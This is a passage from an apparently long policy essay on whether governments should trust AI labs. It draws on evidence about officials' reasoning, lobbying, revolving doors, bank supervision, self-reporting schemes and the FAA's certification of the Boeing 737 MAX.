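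Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect a typical participant who read six new studies. That person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when a correct reading of the studies would give 4.1. The range in which the person was 95% sure the truth lay would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, so on these figures overconfidence is a bigger problem than optimism.

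For AI, neglecting precision may be the more worrying habit, because the results that labs show officials can rest on very different amounts of testing. If a model refuses 19 of 20 dangerous requests, its refusal rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. If it refuses 1,900 of 2,000, the true rate is probably between 94% and 96%. An official who hears "95%" in both cases and treats them alike is badly informed, even though the figure is accurate. Reporting sample sizes may be an easy remedy, since Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw equivalent confidence intervals.

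The Brazilian officials did not show a similar bias towards good news, and they did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought. The two samples differ in country, profession and task, so it isn't clear which is the better guide to officials who work on AI. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus in the wider literature that policymakers are highly averse to changing their beliefs and reason their way back to their first choice. That description fits the quarter of Brazilian officials who did not change their beliefs, but not the average Brazilian official.

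Hiring specialists would not necessarily remove these errors. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between officials, aid staff and researchers, although their samples may have been too small to detect a modest one. Officials did start out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain of them, even though they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville suspect that this is because the groups had previously seen different evidence. If so, regularly seeing evidence should help officials, and that evidence need not come from a company with an interest in the answer.

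Officials may also give little weight to whether a claim rests on an experiment. Nakajima (2021) had education officials in US states and districts choose between studies. They preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. An official with the same preferences might not ask whether a lab's claim about its product's benefits came from a controlled trial or from a survey of satisfied customers.

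### A trusted adviser against the evidence

Most of these experiments vary the information participants receive but not its source. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) is closer to the question of trust, because its participants weighed an expert's recommendation against measured results. According to a World Bank presentation on the study, the sample was 156 policy professionals from five workshops. They took part in a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features. Researchers use the choices to work out how much of one feature people would give up for another.

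Policymakers were willing to accept a programme whose estimated effect on school enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Vivalt and colleagues point out that most programmes have a total effect smaller than this.

This premium may be reasonable, because a local expert may know that the roads flood in term time or that the teachers' union will resist, and a study from another country cannot capture that. The same policymakers put a similar premium, 6.4 points, on an impact evaluation from their own country, so they seem to value local knowledge in either form. But the finding shows how much evidence a recommendation can outweigh. A lab's staff are the nearest thing to local experts on an unreleased model, and officials might give their advice a similar premium even on questions where the lab has a large bias. A different experiment would have to test whether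 officials reduce the premium when they learn who pays the expert, which is probably the more important question for AI policy.

### Attention to AI in state legislatures

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* reports a field experiment on AI policy. Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information about AI, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Some of the expert and story emails stressed technological competition, and others stressed ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

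Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on links and by webinar registration and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so the absolute changes can be small. For example, if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring engagement to 6.7%.

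These outcomes don't show that any legislator learned anything, changed her mind or voted differently. A click is an early step toward better policy, and the Brazilian experiment suggests that many officials drop out at each later step. A story also did as well as expert information, which is a little discouraging because a story can be vivid and true without showing how common the problem is. Labs have technical knowledge that few others can match, but this experiment gives no reason to think that such knowledge alone gets legislators' attention, and a campaigner who describes one wrongful arrest may get just as much.

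Legislative offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which fits the idea that information is most valuable to people who have little of it. But offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024) see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. A lab's offer of free briefings would have the same problem if it depended on legislators having staff with time to attend.

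The emails went out in late 2021, before most legislators had strong views on AI. Schiff and Schiff report that ethical and economic themes worked equally well then, regardless of the legislator's party. That may have changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan and examines what sets off partisan division. Once parties have taken sides, legislators may care more about who sent an email than about its content.

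Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from others and group deliberation affect the positions legislators take on policy proposals. These positions are a better outcome than clicks for testing the claim about labs, though they still aren't policy.

### Who gets a meeting

Before a lab can inform an official, it needs the official's time. Political scientists have long suspected that donations buy some of that time, but observational data can't settle the question. Interest groups give money to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators like to meet groups that agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if donations had no effect. Conversely, if groups give mainly to skeptical legislators, donations may increase access and still appear to do nothing. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional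 Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) cites a review of research on campaign finance in which more than 75% of the work was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

Their own experiment avoided both problems. CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It requested meetings with the offices of all 191 representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, around a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend. Each request described them, at random, as either constituents or donors. All of them were donors, so the offices differed only in whether they had been told this.

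Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices knew that they would be meeting donors. In a draft of the study, only 2.4% of offices in the non-donor condition offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a press report quoted by the Election Law Blog.

Kalla and Broockman do not settle on one cause for the difference. Offices might have wanted money, taken the donations as a sign of expertise or shared views, or concluded that an organisation that mentions its donors cares more about the bill. Any of these would favour groups with donors to mention. In a brief on the study, Kalla and Broockman add that the people in the experiment were ordinary donors without famous names, and they invite readers to imagine how easily big donors get a hearing. It seems plausible that big donors get one more easily, but this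 is an extrapolation, because the experiment included no big donors.

A second field experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, tested how municipalities in five US states complied with freedom-of-information requests and found no evidence that political donors had greater access. The two results are compatible because the law gives everyone a right to public records, while a congressional office can choose whether to grant a meeting with the member. Money and status can have more influence where officials have discretion, as they do over the private briefings and phone calls that make up a close relationship between a lab and a government.

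None of this shows that access changes policy. Kalla and Broockman measured whether a meeting was offered at a given level, and they describe access as often necessary for influence but not sufficient. Even when a visitor persuades nobody, the meeting takes time that the official could have given to another group. In the formal models, opposed advisers are much more useful than a single adviser. If labs can get meetings that their critics can't, officials may become better informed about AI but still hear only one side of each dispute.

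### Who picks and pays the auditor

Officials can rely less on a company's word if someone else checks it, but the checker may also have a close relationship with the company. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this problem in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that assigned auditors to firms at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had their work rechecked.

Each change removes a different reason for an auditor to go easy on a firm. A firm that picks its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, so auditors who want repeat business learn to be lenient even if no one offers a bribe. Under random assignment, a lenient report no longer helps an auditor get next year's work. Payment from a central pool stops the firm from withholding a fee until it likes the findings. An auditor whom the firm can't influence might still make up a reading to save effort,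 but rechecks discourage this because a second measurement can expose a false one.

Testing a package like this can show whether independence and checking work in combination, but not how much each contributes. More honest reports would leave the regulator better informed, which is the second link in the chain from trust to public benefit. Cleaner air would also require factories to change what they do, perhaps because they expect the regulator to act on an honest report. Proposals for outside auditors or evaluators inside AI labs raise the same questions about who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

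The Gujarat team's later trial concerned inspectors' discretion, which Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to preserve. An inspector who can choose which firms to visit can concentrate on those she suspects, so how well discretion works depends partly on her information. In AI, that information may come mainly from the labs she inspects.

Batrancea and colleagues studied how trust in authorities and the power of those authorities relate to tax compliance in 44 countries. To separate the effects of trust and power, an experiment has to vary them independently, so that different people face an authority that is trusted but weak, powerful but distrusted, both trusted and powerful, or neither. If people comply with a powerful authority whether or not they trust it, trust is mainly a substitute for enforcement. If trust still increases compliance when enforcement is strong, a government gains by being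 both fair and strict.

A taxpayer's trust in the state resembles a lab's trust in a government, so we can't learn from it about officials who trust a lab too much. The comparison is also loose because tax authorities deal with millions of people, know roughly what an honest return looks like and can fine anyone who files a false one. A government that deals with a handful of labs may not know which tests to ask about. If it needs a lab's cooperation to find out, its power to keep the lab honest depends partly on its relationship with the lab.

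## Statistical studies of close ties in other regulated industries

Researchers can seldom decide which officials and companies become close, so economists have estimated the effects of close ties by studying events that change who deals with whom. For example, a lobbyist may lose her best connection when a senator retires, and state and federal examiners may take turns inspecting the same bank on a fixed schedule. Most of these studies measure something that tends to accompany trust, rather than trust itself, such as having worked for a politician or later taking a job in the industry one used to regulate.

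### What lobbyists' clients pay for

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tests whether companies pay lobbyists mainly for their knowledge of a subject or for their connections to officials. Paying mainly for connections would suggest that companies keep close to officials to gain access more than to inform them. The paper studies former congressional staff who had become lobbyists and whose old boss then left office. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, so a sudden fall in her revenue probably comes from the lost connection.

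The data came from reports that US lobbying firms had to file every six months, from 1998 to 2008. The researchers measured how each lobbyist's revenue changed after their former boss left office, and compared this with the change for lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, had stayed. Eighty-eight lobbyists had a former boss who left the Senate. Their revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for a lobbyist with median revenue. Revenue had shown no clear trend before the departure, dropped within six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later.

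The loss depended on how powerful the politician had been. It was 36% when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% when the senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither committee had no detectable loss.

A former aide also knows how her old boss thinks and what he will accept, and that knowledge loses its value when he leaves, so the 24% reflects more than friendship. It is also a measure of what clients pay, which is weak evidence of what they get. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients get a return, although clients who pay this much presumably expect one.

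*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines a similar question using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It tracks what lobbyists did when members of Congress changed committees. If a member moves from health to defence, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should stay with health, while one who sells access to that member should take up defence. Many lobbyists followed the member. Lobbyists and politicians who were already connected took up between 17% and 77% more new subjects together than those who were not, depending on which other differences the researchers held constant. Lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party.

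Clients paid more for lobbyists' connections than for their expertise. A lobbying contract cost 8% to 10% more if it included a lobbyist connected to a politician who worked on the subject, and 3% to 5% more if it included a specialist in the subject. On an average contract of $63,200, a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300.

Both measures are rough. Bertrand and colleagues counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had donated to the politician's campaign. When they checked this against 127 lobbyists who had relatives in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to those relatives, so the measure misses many close ties. They counted a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of her work each year, by value, was on one subject. A lobbyist can work only on energy for years without understanding how a reactor works, and if many of the "specialists" were like that, the figures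 understate the value of real expertise.

The same data contain some evidence that politicians use lobbyists to learn. In Krishna and Morgan's model, advisers with opposite biases are the most informative, so a politician who wants information should be more willing to hear from the other side when the adviser is an expert. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share among specialists was about 9 percentage points higher. But party is a poor measure of bias on a particular rule, since a Republican and a Democrat may both be working for drug companies. Specialists from the opposing party also made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to an average politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1%.

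These results are compatible with the case for trust, because connections may make information usable. Bertrand and colleagues quote the congressman John Boehner, who wrote in 2006 that the House needs some trust in lobbyists to function, and that without long-standing personal relationships members could not tell which lobbyists were honest. If he was right, clients pay extra for connected lobbyists partly because legislators believe them, and a company making false claims would have the same reason to pay.

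Nobody has measured whether the public gains or loses from these ties. Bombardini and Trebbi's review, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, lists two unsolved problems: how to account for lobbying's effect on the policies governments choose, and how to determine how far those policies depart from the general public's interests.

### Leniency or diligence

The revolving door is the movement of staff between government posts and the industry those posts oversee. The usual worry, which economists call the "rent seeking" hypothesis, is that an official who hopes for a job with a company will go easy on it. Under the opposing "human capital" hypothesis, she will work harder. As Chicago Booth Review's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) explains, inside knowledge of complex rules can make an official more attractive to a bank, which gives her a reason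 to build and display that knowledge. An examiner who finds a risk that one bank has hidden well shows that she could help another bank anticipate its regulators.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners were lenient toward law firms they might want to join. Many examiners leave after a few years to join firms that file patent applications for inventors. These firms pay better and advertise how many former examiners they employ. Until they leave, examiners rule on applications from these firms. Each letter from the patent office names the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows who made the decision. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' work, but the paper describes this as mostly a rubber stamp.

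A July 2024 revision of the study used about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015, of which the patent office granted 63%. The office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in a technical field, so an examiner cannot look generous by picking easy cases from a favoured firm. The study compares an examiner's decisions on the firm that later hired her with her decisions on other firms, adjusting for how often each firm succeeds with other examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. A firm with 67 successes in every 100 applications would have had about 76 to 79 if its future employees had judged them all.

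The main threat to this result is that an examiner may happen to receive several excellent applications from one firm, grant them on their merits, and then want to work there because the applications were so good. Tabakovic and Wollmann present three pieces of evidence against this explanation. First, examiners were also lenient to other firms near the one that hired them. Grant rates were about 8.5 percentage points higher for the hiring firm and about 5 points higher for other firms in the same postal area. Second, the effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, which is unrelated to the merits of any one firm's applications. Third, where examiners had studied predicted where they would go, and those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern.

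The fourth answer is that the future employers' applications do not seem to have been better. If they had been, later inventors should have cited the resulting patents more often, but they cited them 21% to 27% less. Citations are an imperfect measure of a patent's worth. Still, this is one of the few studies of the revolving door that show harm to the public as well as a favour to a firm, because even a weak patent stops other people from using the idea.

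Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same patterns in the data as an explicit bargain. They also warn against concluding that governments should stop officials from taking such jobs, because the prospect of one may attract able people to government and make them work harder there.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, the published version of a 2014 paper by deHaan, Koh and colleagues, follows the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of them left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

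The researchers measured how hard the commission had pressed each case by the share of investors' losses it collected as damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. An early version of the study, quoted in IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows*, reports that the commission pressed harder by all three measures when its lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against it. The published version concludes that the evidence as a whole fits the human-capital hypothesis, but also reports some evidence of rent seeking.

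Nobody assigned these cases at random. If managers gave the strongest cases to the most talented lawyers, and law firms then hired those lawyers, future defence lawyers would have tougher records even if the prospect of a job had not changed how they worked. The data also cover only cases that the commission brought, so they exclude any investigation that a lawyer persuaded colleagues to drop as a favour to a company. The Project On Government Oversight campaigns against the revolving door, but it makes a fair point in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that this kind of study may miss the practice's subtle effects. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on whether departing staff weaken the commission inconclusive.

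The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the SEC result does not show how lawyers treat particular defendants. A lawyer could be tough in general but go easy on the one firm she hopes to join, and only a comparison within each lawyer's own cases would reveal this. The two jobs also differ in who sees the work. A prosecution is public, so every law firm in the city can see how good the lawyer is. A decision on a patent application is seen mostly by the firm that filed it, and a strict decision is unlikely to impress that firm. If this explanation is right, officials will be more diligent where outsiders can see and judge their work. It is a guess from two cases, and neither study was designed to test it.

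### When strictness serves the official

Other work on the revolving door mostly finds no softening. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more people moved into regulatory jobs when enforcement was intense. They regard this as the opposite of what would happen if regulators traded favours for jobs. They also found very few former regulators speaking for private companies at meetings about the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. But job moves are indirect evidence. Agencies probably recruit when they have a lot of enforcement to do, whatever their staff hope to do next, and Lucca and colleagues do not compare how the same official treated different banks.

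Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that officials across US federal agencies who moved between government and business oversaw more rules, and more complex ones, and took more enforcement actions than other officials. The researchers read this as evidence against regulatory capture. It could also mean that agencies give the most demanding work to their most capable people, whom companies then want to hire.

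More rules and enforcement do not necessarily improve policy either. In *The revolving door*, Zheng reviews studies that mostly find no evidence of capture, or find that officials become more aggressive, and proposes a third motive, market expansion, in which officials may favour rules that increase demand for people like themselves. A rule that takes a former insider to interpret creates jobs for former insiders, even if it does little for the public. The "diligent" official of the human-capital hypothesis and the self-interested official of Zheng's theory could have identical records of activity. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the rules worked, which they mostly cannot learn from studies of careers.

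Strictness alone does not show that an agency is independent, because an agency can be strict with the companies it regulates and still serve its own staff's interests. In that case, its officials have a bias that the companies did not create.

### What companies gain from former officials

The two hypotheses concern officials before they leave. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines what happens at the company afterwards, and its results are fairly encouraging. The study covers US financial companies that hired former regulators as senior executives or board members between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after the hire, measures of the company's risk fell and its risk management became more active. The change was largest when the person hired came from a prudential regulator, which directly monitors how much risk financial companies take. Unregulated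 companies showed no such change.

The revolving door may therefore also bring useful knowledge into a bank, as a former examiner teaches it what examiners worry about. But companies choose when to hire. A board that has decided to become more careful might recruit a former regulator as part of the plan, and risk would have fallen without her. A company might also hire one after a bad year, when its risk was likely to fall anyway.

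*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that when companies announced the appointment of a former regulator, their share prices rose that day by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry, according to the journal's summary. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million. The rise doesn't show whether investors expected better management or gentler treatment from the former regulator's old colleagues.

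Hiring former regulators is common in finance. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites Shive and Forster's finding that 31% of 994 listed financial companies had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. The benefits may go mainly to companies that are already strong. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified banks in the United States and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", their term for the valuable asset that regulators bring from government. They argue that this gives those banks unequal influence and distorts the economy. Even if hiring a former official made every bank safer, smaller competitors could still lose, and a study of only the hiring banks would not measure that harm.

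### Two supervisors for the same bank

Regulators can also be close to firms through geography. A state agency shares a city, a labour market and often a set of politicians with the banks it supervises, while a federal agency is responsible for the whole country. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) makes an unusually clean comparison of the two, because state and federal examiners take turns examining most state-chartered US banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Both apply the same rules to the same bank, so if one kind of examiner consistently gives worse ratings, the difference must come from the examiners.

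*Inconsistent Regulators* covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Examiners assessed each bank every 12 or 18 months and rated it from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The study found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital relative to their risks when a federal agency was in charge. Federal examinations seem to have changed what banks disclosed as well as their ratings.

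Agarwal and colleagues found in their 2013 revision that banks the state agency had treated more leniently than the federal one were more likely to end up in severe distress, which suggests that federal examiners were not too harsh. This finding is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because the rota does not determine which states are lenient. State officials may be most reluctant to mark banks down where the local economy is already in trouble, and banks in such places would fail more often under any supervisor.

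The 2012 version of the paper says that regulatory capture could explain part of the difference between states. The 2013 version instead attributes the leniency to regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and it finds no support for corruption, in which it includes the revolving door. A state official who spares a bank because a downgrade might cut lending to local shops has not traded the rating for personal gain, and the bank may not have asked for leniency. This isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires the industry to have intended the shift, but the bank still gets a better rating than it deserves and depositors still bear the risk.

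### Companies that police themselves

Some governments and industries have gone further and relied on companies to report on, or regulate, themselves. King and Lenox (2000) studied one such scheme, Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that the US chemical industry's trade association adopted for its members. At the time, members that ignored the code faced no explicit penalty. King and Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies did.

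Companies' reasons for joining could distort the comparison. A company with a poor reputation had the most to gain from being seen to join, and it may also have had the oldest plants and the hardest problems to fix. The code may therefore not have made any company worse. But the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that a public promise is enough, and it suggests that a scheme without penalties can attract companies that want credit without doing the work.

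Toffel and Short got a more favourable result from a scheme backed by law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short compared facilities that had reported themselves with similar ones that had not. The self-reporting facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and the agency shifted its inspections away from them. On this evidence, the agency's trust was warranted and freed inspectors to inspect other facilities.

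Here too, the companies chose whether to take part. Managers who volunteer a violation are probably more conscientious to begin with, and matching companies on size, industry and past record cannot account for that. This matters a great deal to a government that hopes a new reporting scheme will improve the companies that join, but hardly matters to an agency deciding where to send inspectors, which can use the reports to identify good companies even if reporting did not make them good. In related work, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to follow through on promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. That counts against the fear that monitoring makes companies less candid, at least among companies that already know they may be inspected.

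Surveys can measure trust more directly than studies of jobs and donations, which don't separate trust from contact. The TiGRE project surveyed regulators, companies and interest groups in Europe about how far they trust one another. A company can be in constant contact with a regulator it does not trust, and a citizens' group may trust a regulator it never meets. But companies may trust a regulator because it is competent and fair, or because it gives them what they want, which should worry everyone else. Interest groups' answers help distinguish these reasons, since a regulator that companies trust and their critics do not is more likely to be serving the companies. To connect trust with better regulation, researchers would also need an outside measure of results, such as food poisoning or data breaches, and a way to rule out that good results created the trust.

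### How far AI resembles these industries

Studies of lobbying, patents and banking agree that outcomes depend partly on who deals with whom, even when the formal rules stay the same. Clients pay extra for a lobbyist's relationship with a particular official, patent examiners treat particular firms better, and a bank's rating depends partly on which regulator's turn it is to examine it. The studies disagree about the direction of these effects, especially about whether hoping for a job makes officials more lenient. Where researchers could measure something the public cares about, leniency went with weaker patents and more fragile banks. The EPA's programme did well, but there the trust followed a sacrifice by the company, and inspectors could still return.

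AI differs from these industries in ways that affect each result. A patent examiner can choose among many law firms, but an official who tests the most capable AI models and wants to keep doing similar work can move to only a few labs, which are the companies she tests. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were also lenient toward other employers they might have joined, and in AI that group could be nearly the whole regulated industry. The gap between government and industry pay is probably wider in AI too. A junior patent examiner could earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year in 2024, against $100,000 to $160,000 for a new patent agent or attorney, and labs compete for technical staff with far more money than law firms do.

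The diligence hypothesis could still hold for AI testers, because any lab would value someone known for finding dangerous behaviour that a lab had missed. That depends largely on whether anyone else learns what the tester found. If test results stay confidential between the lab and the government, the lab is the main audience for her work, and her position is closer to the patent examiner's than to the SEC lawyer's. Publishing more of the findings, with the testers' names, might give testers more reason to be thorough, but it might also make labs less willing to grant access.

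The banking study describes a danger that would remain even if no official ever took a job at a lab. State supervisors seem to have been lenient partly because they cared about the local economy. A government that sees its AI companies as a source of growth or national strength has a similar reason to interpret ambiguous test results generously, and cooling-off rules for departing staff would not remove it. The rota suggests a partial remedy. If two testing bodies that answer to different authorities took turns examining the same models, a persistent gap between their findings would show that at least one of them was wrong. However, measuring that gap as precisely as Agarwal and colleagues measured the one between bank supervisors would take many more models than labs now release in a year.

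Self-reporting may transfer least well to AI. A company that reports a spill knows that an inspector might have found it anyway by sampling the river, but officials seldom have an independent way to check an unreleased model.

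## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power and banking

US commercial aviation has relied on self-reporting for fifty years, and its safety record strongly supports trust between companies and a regulator. But the same regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let Boeing employees approve much of the work on the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Comparing successes and failures within one agency avoids some of the differences in law and national custom that complicate comparisons between countries.

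### Reporting mistakes without punishment

A pilot who drifts off her assigned altitude and corrects it in time may be the only person who knows why it happened. If she expects to lose her licence, she will probably say nothing. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives her a reason to report the mistake. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA set up the programme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew.

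The FAA soon decided that more people would report if somebody else received the reports, so it chose NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA time-stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Its staff then remove any other details that could identify the people involved, pass urgent hazards to the FAA and publish what they learn. The FAA promises not to ask who filed a report, and its regulations forbid it to use reports as evidence against anybody. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

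The reporter also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The agency may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
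- she sent her report within ten days.

NASA warns that its promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and it forwards such reports with the names still attached.

These rules require very little trust in the reporter's motives. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, which is most useful when someone else, such as an air traffic controller, may also have noticed the mistake. When nobody else could know, the waiver is less useful, and the FAA depends more on the pilot's conscience. So the number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. The pilot-training site Boldmethod puts the total since 1976 at over 1.5 million, which is good evidence that people are willing to use the system but not much help in estimating how many crashes it has prevented.

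Airlines run a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The committee agrees on a remedy, such as retraining, instead of a penalty. ASAP does not protect people who break rules deliberately or work drunk. Unlike ASRS, it lets the regulator help decide what happens after a report, so employees have to trust the regulator more. The US road-safety agency credits voluntary reporting in aviation with better training, operations and maintenance (NHTSA, 2016), though this is an official judgement rather than a measured effect.

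### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Individual reports reveal hazards, but somebody still has to decide what to do about them. In February 1997, a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government agencies, airlines and manufacturers, formed that year to pursue it.

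According to a CAST presentation hosted by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, CAST members analyse safety data, agree on the main problems and possible remedies, and choose priorities by consensus. Each organisation then carries out its part voluntarily.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the reference site SKYbrary, is less careful and attributes the whole 83% to the measures CAST chose. NASA recounts that the partnership also won the Collier Trophy, a major aviation award, after the airlines' own trade association nominated it.

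Deaths did fall sharply, but the evidence that the partnership caused this is a before-and-after comparison, mostly reported by organisations that took part. Fatal crashes are so rare that one more or one fewer can noticeably change a year's figure. The FAA also required airlines to adopt some of CAST's remedies, including equipment that warns crews when they are about to fly into a hillside, so part of the improvement came from compulsion. To isolate the partnership's effect, researchers would need to compare the United States with countries that had similar aircraft and rules but no such body.

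The partnership still probably helped, because its members had good reasons to be honest with each other. A crash at one airline frightens passengers at every airline, and an airline gains little by hiding how its crew misread an instrument. In the formal models' terms, the companies had little bias on these questions.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had a lot to gain from diverting the FAA's attention. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The report is partisan in origin, but other investigations support its main findings on what the FAA knew.

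The FAA has to certify a new airliner before US airlines can fly it, but it lacks the staff to check every part. The law allows it to delegate checks to the manufacturer's qualified employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" had a duty to act for the FAA while they worked for the company. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

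Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher up, which tended to make the nose rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, the company added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

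In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. At least four of the authorized representatives knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents recording the result.

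Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. In the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the tail. One of the authorized representatives agreed.

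Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But it quotes an international panel of aviation authorities, which found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, delivered to groups that did not talk to each other. The panel thought the agency's technical staff would probably have demanded a special review if they had fully understood MCAS.

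In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed had been talking to Boeing for years, but they made this safety decision without knowing about the redesign, which they learned of only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the managers' approval and the request to the FAA.

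### Why the FAA did not find out

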